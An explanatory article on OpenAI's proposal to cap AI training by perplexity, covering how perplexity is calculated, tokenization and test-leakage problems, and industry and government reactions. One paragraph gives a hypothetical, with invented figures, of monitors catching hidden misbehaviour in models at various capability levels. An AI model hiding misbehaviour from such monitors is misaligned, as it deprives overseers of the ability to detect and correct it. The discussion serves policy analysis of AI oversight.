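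Both companies would let developers go further only if they have safeguards. Amodei would give a public authority the power to stop a developer that lacks them. OpenAI doesn't say who would have that power, but it has suggested how to measure capability. The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, with revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, complains that Anthropic prefers capability evaluations but hasn't named a concrete alternative to perplexity. Amodei's waiting period also needs a measure of capability, since somebody has to decide when a model is "much more capable" than the last one.

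### What perplexity measures

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score it, testers take a text the model hasn't seen and look at the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss.

If a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one prediction and 1/8 in the next, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 2.08. The loss is their average, 1.39, and the perplexity is 4, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.39, and a loss of 1.9 gives 6.69. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

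Pachocki reports the loss, which he calls log-perplexity, on code from inside OpenAI. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A model OpenAI tried on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | "Groundbreaking" results |
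| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | New capabilities that he can't predict |

The main advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute limit is that it accounts for algorithmic efficiency. Suppose one developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, and another reaches the same loss with 6.7 × 10^24 by using methods three times as efficient. The European compute limit falls between the two, but a perplexity limit would treat them alike. A perplexity limit would also work regardless of how much of the research AI had done, so nobody would have to decide what share of the work a model "leads" before applying it.

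Compute has the advantage that developers know the total before training starts. But they can also use smaller runs to forecast a model's loss and can measure it during training, so they could stop a run when it reaches a limit. That would be harder with a test of whether the finished model can break into a browser.

### Where the line would go

The scaling laws that make perplexity predictable also make it hard to find a natural place for a threshold. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to C^−0.15, where C is compute and the exponent is the one Pistillo and Villalobos used for their fine-tuning rule. Every tenfold increase in compute then cuts that part of the loss by 29%, whether the developer starts from 10^22 operations or 10^26, so the curve has no bend at 0.70 or anywhere else that would mark a threshold.

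Pachocki answers that capabilities appear suddenly as scores improve. But he matched them to scores afterwards, and he says it was not at all clear beforehand that they would appear at those values. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, in a comment that thezvi quotes, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore an extrapolation from one company's models and a weak reason to expect a particular danger there.

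Monitorability could be a better reason for choosing a particular limit. Suppose monitors catch 99% of hidden misbehaviour in models at 0.80, 95% at 0.75 and 80% at 0.70 (the figures are invented). If developers agree that they need to catch 95%, the limit belongs at 0.75, and better monitors would let them move it. This would make OpenAI's idea of limits that evolve with safety techniques somewhat more concrete. Nobody has published a curve like this for several companies' models, and choosing 95% would still be a judgement about how much risk to accept.

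Even the amount of progress between two thresholds is uncertain, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss, or floor. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the floor is above zero. Moving from 0.80 to 0.70 would halve the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.60, but cut it by only a quarter if the floor were 0.40. With the exponent above, halving the avoidable loss is equivalent to using about a hundred times as much compute, and cutting it by a quarter to using about seven times as much. Pachocki acknowledges that smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. Evenly spaced limits would therefore allow bigger and bigger leaps.

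### Different tokens, different scores

Perplexity is an average per token, and companies split text into tokens differently, so one model can have a much better perplexity than another that predicts the same text equally well. Suppose two models give a 1,000-byte passage the same probability, whose negative natural logarithm is 400. If one model splits the passage into 250 tokens, its loss is 1.6 per token and its perplexity is 4.95. If the other splits it into 320, its loss is 1.25 and its perplexity is 3.49.

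Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. A company could also move away from a limit just by switching to longer tokens. thezvi is concerned that OpenAI's own graph may not correct for a change in how its models split text after GPT-4.

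The remedy is to divide by something the developer can't choose. Bits per byte is

(loss × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes),

which comes to 0.58 for both models in the example. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI group, suggested this measure for comparisons between laboratories. Microsoft didn't need it for its own first comparison. Its MAI-2 Base model splits text the same way as OpenAI's, and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data. The model scored 0.819, which Suleyman put in the same ballpark as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

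### The choice of test text

Using bits per byte doesn't settle which text to test models on. Code suits OpenAI because so much of its work involves code, but Pachocki accepts that performance on code was a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI had trained them on. A DNA model like Evo 2 would be terrible at predicting OpenAI's code, even if it were very useful to someone designing a virus. A shared standard would need a mixture of texts, and somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each kind.

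The test text can also leak into the training data. If a model has memorized 5% of the test and predicts that part perfectly, a true loss of 0.80 is measured as 0.76, assuming the memorized part was of average difficulty. On OpenAI's scale, that drop is enough to make a model look like the one that solved open mathematics problems.

Companies are tempted to let this happen on an ordinary benchmark because they want a good score, but a company facing a limit would want a bad one. It might choose test text that its model predicts poorly, or submit a weaker version of the model. A regulator would have to guard against both kinds of distortion.

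Secret test sets would deal with part of this problem. An independent body could hold text written after a model's training data ended and replace it regularly, so that no developer could train on it or pick the passages. Since one batch of text may be easier to predict than another, the testers would have to run some older models on each new batch for comparison. They would also need the probabilities the model assigns to the text, which companies don't normally show customers, and a way to run the test without giving the developer the text. Evaluators working inside the companies could probably arrange this, and could check that the tested model was the one the company used.

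### Progress that perplexity misses

The most serious weakness is that perplexity describes a model at the end of pre-training. Pachocki says that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases capability without reducing perplexity. Giving a finished model better tools or more time to compute doesn't change the perplexity of the underlying pre-trained model either.

OpenAI's figures show how much a perplexity limit can miss. As thezvi reads the graph, perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit a little beyond GPT-4, they could have built most of those reasoning models without reaching it.

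Since then, the score has become more informative. It has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, and Pachocki attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. But the score could become less informative again if developers had to hold pre-training at a limit, because they would put more effort into whatever the limit didn't measure, much as Nvidia did with the H20's memory bandwidth.

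OpenAI's proposal therefore depends heavily on its "other evaluations." The strictest arrangement would require proof of safeguards when a model crosses either a perplexity threshold or a capability threshold, and testers would give the model tools and plenty of computation. If a model had to cross both thresholds, a developer could avoid the requirement by keeping the model below one of them, as Nvidia did with the A800 chip. OpenAI hasn't specified how the measures would combine.

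### Who has joined in

At first OpenAI had no partners. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) noted that neither Pachocki's post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentioned another developer agreeing to the proposal. Microsoft then published its score and promised to keep reporting progress on a common test set. This supports openness but doesn't commit Microsoft to stopping at any particular score.

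Researchers mostly welcomed the disclosure. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits and hoped other companies would publish theirs. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus was unsure whether it was the right measure for pacing, but thought it much better than compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph was an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI admits that it had little test data, and outsiders can't check the scores because they come from its private code.

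Anthropic had not published equivalent figures. It may have had a legal reason to wait, because the quiet period after its stock-market listing lasted until 14 December, according to thezvi.

### Who gains from a shared limit

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other companies were being as careful, and it says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A shared limit would make other companies pause at the same point. It would also affect how far ahead the leader is. Suppose company A is at 0.74 and company B at 0.82, each lowers its score by 0.01 a month, and the limit is 0.70. A reaches the limit in four months and B in twelve. If adequate safeguards take until month ten to develop, and B can adopt them when it reaches the limit, A's lead shrinks from eight months to two.

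So the leading company has something to lose from a common limit, which counts against the suspicion that such proposals only protect the leaders. But new companies may lose more, because they would have to pay for the same proof of safety from much smaller budgets, under rules the leaders had helped to write. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made this objection to Amodei's plan and added that Amodei had ignored how officials might misuse the power to stop a model.

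Anthropic's motives have also drawn criticism. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Amodei's essay appeared 11 days after the company's shares began trading. In it he announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, a delay the company had already disclosed to investors in October as a business risk. Nobody outside Anthropic can verify the old start date or the new one, but the critic believes the delay is real because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The stronger complaint is that Anthropic alone decides when to resume. A limit that outsiders could measure would help with that, whatever Anthropic's motives.

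A company can publish a score on its own, but agreeing with competitors to hold back development is legally riskier. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei accepted in his September essay that American companies would need the government to waive antitrust rules before they could coordinate the pace of development.

Governments were unenthusiastic about that essay, which came out before both November proposals. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the idea an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies". According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, may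 be more likely to pass a law like the one Amodei proposed, but Trump could veto it.
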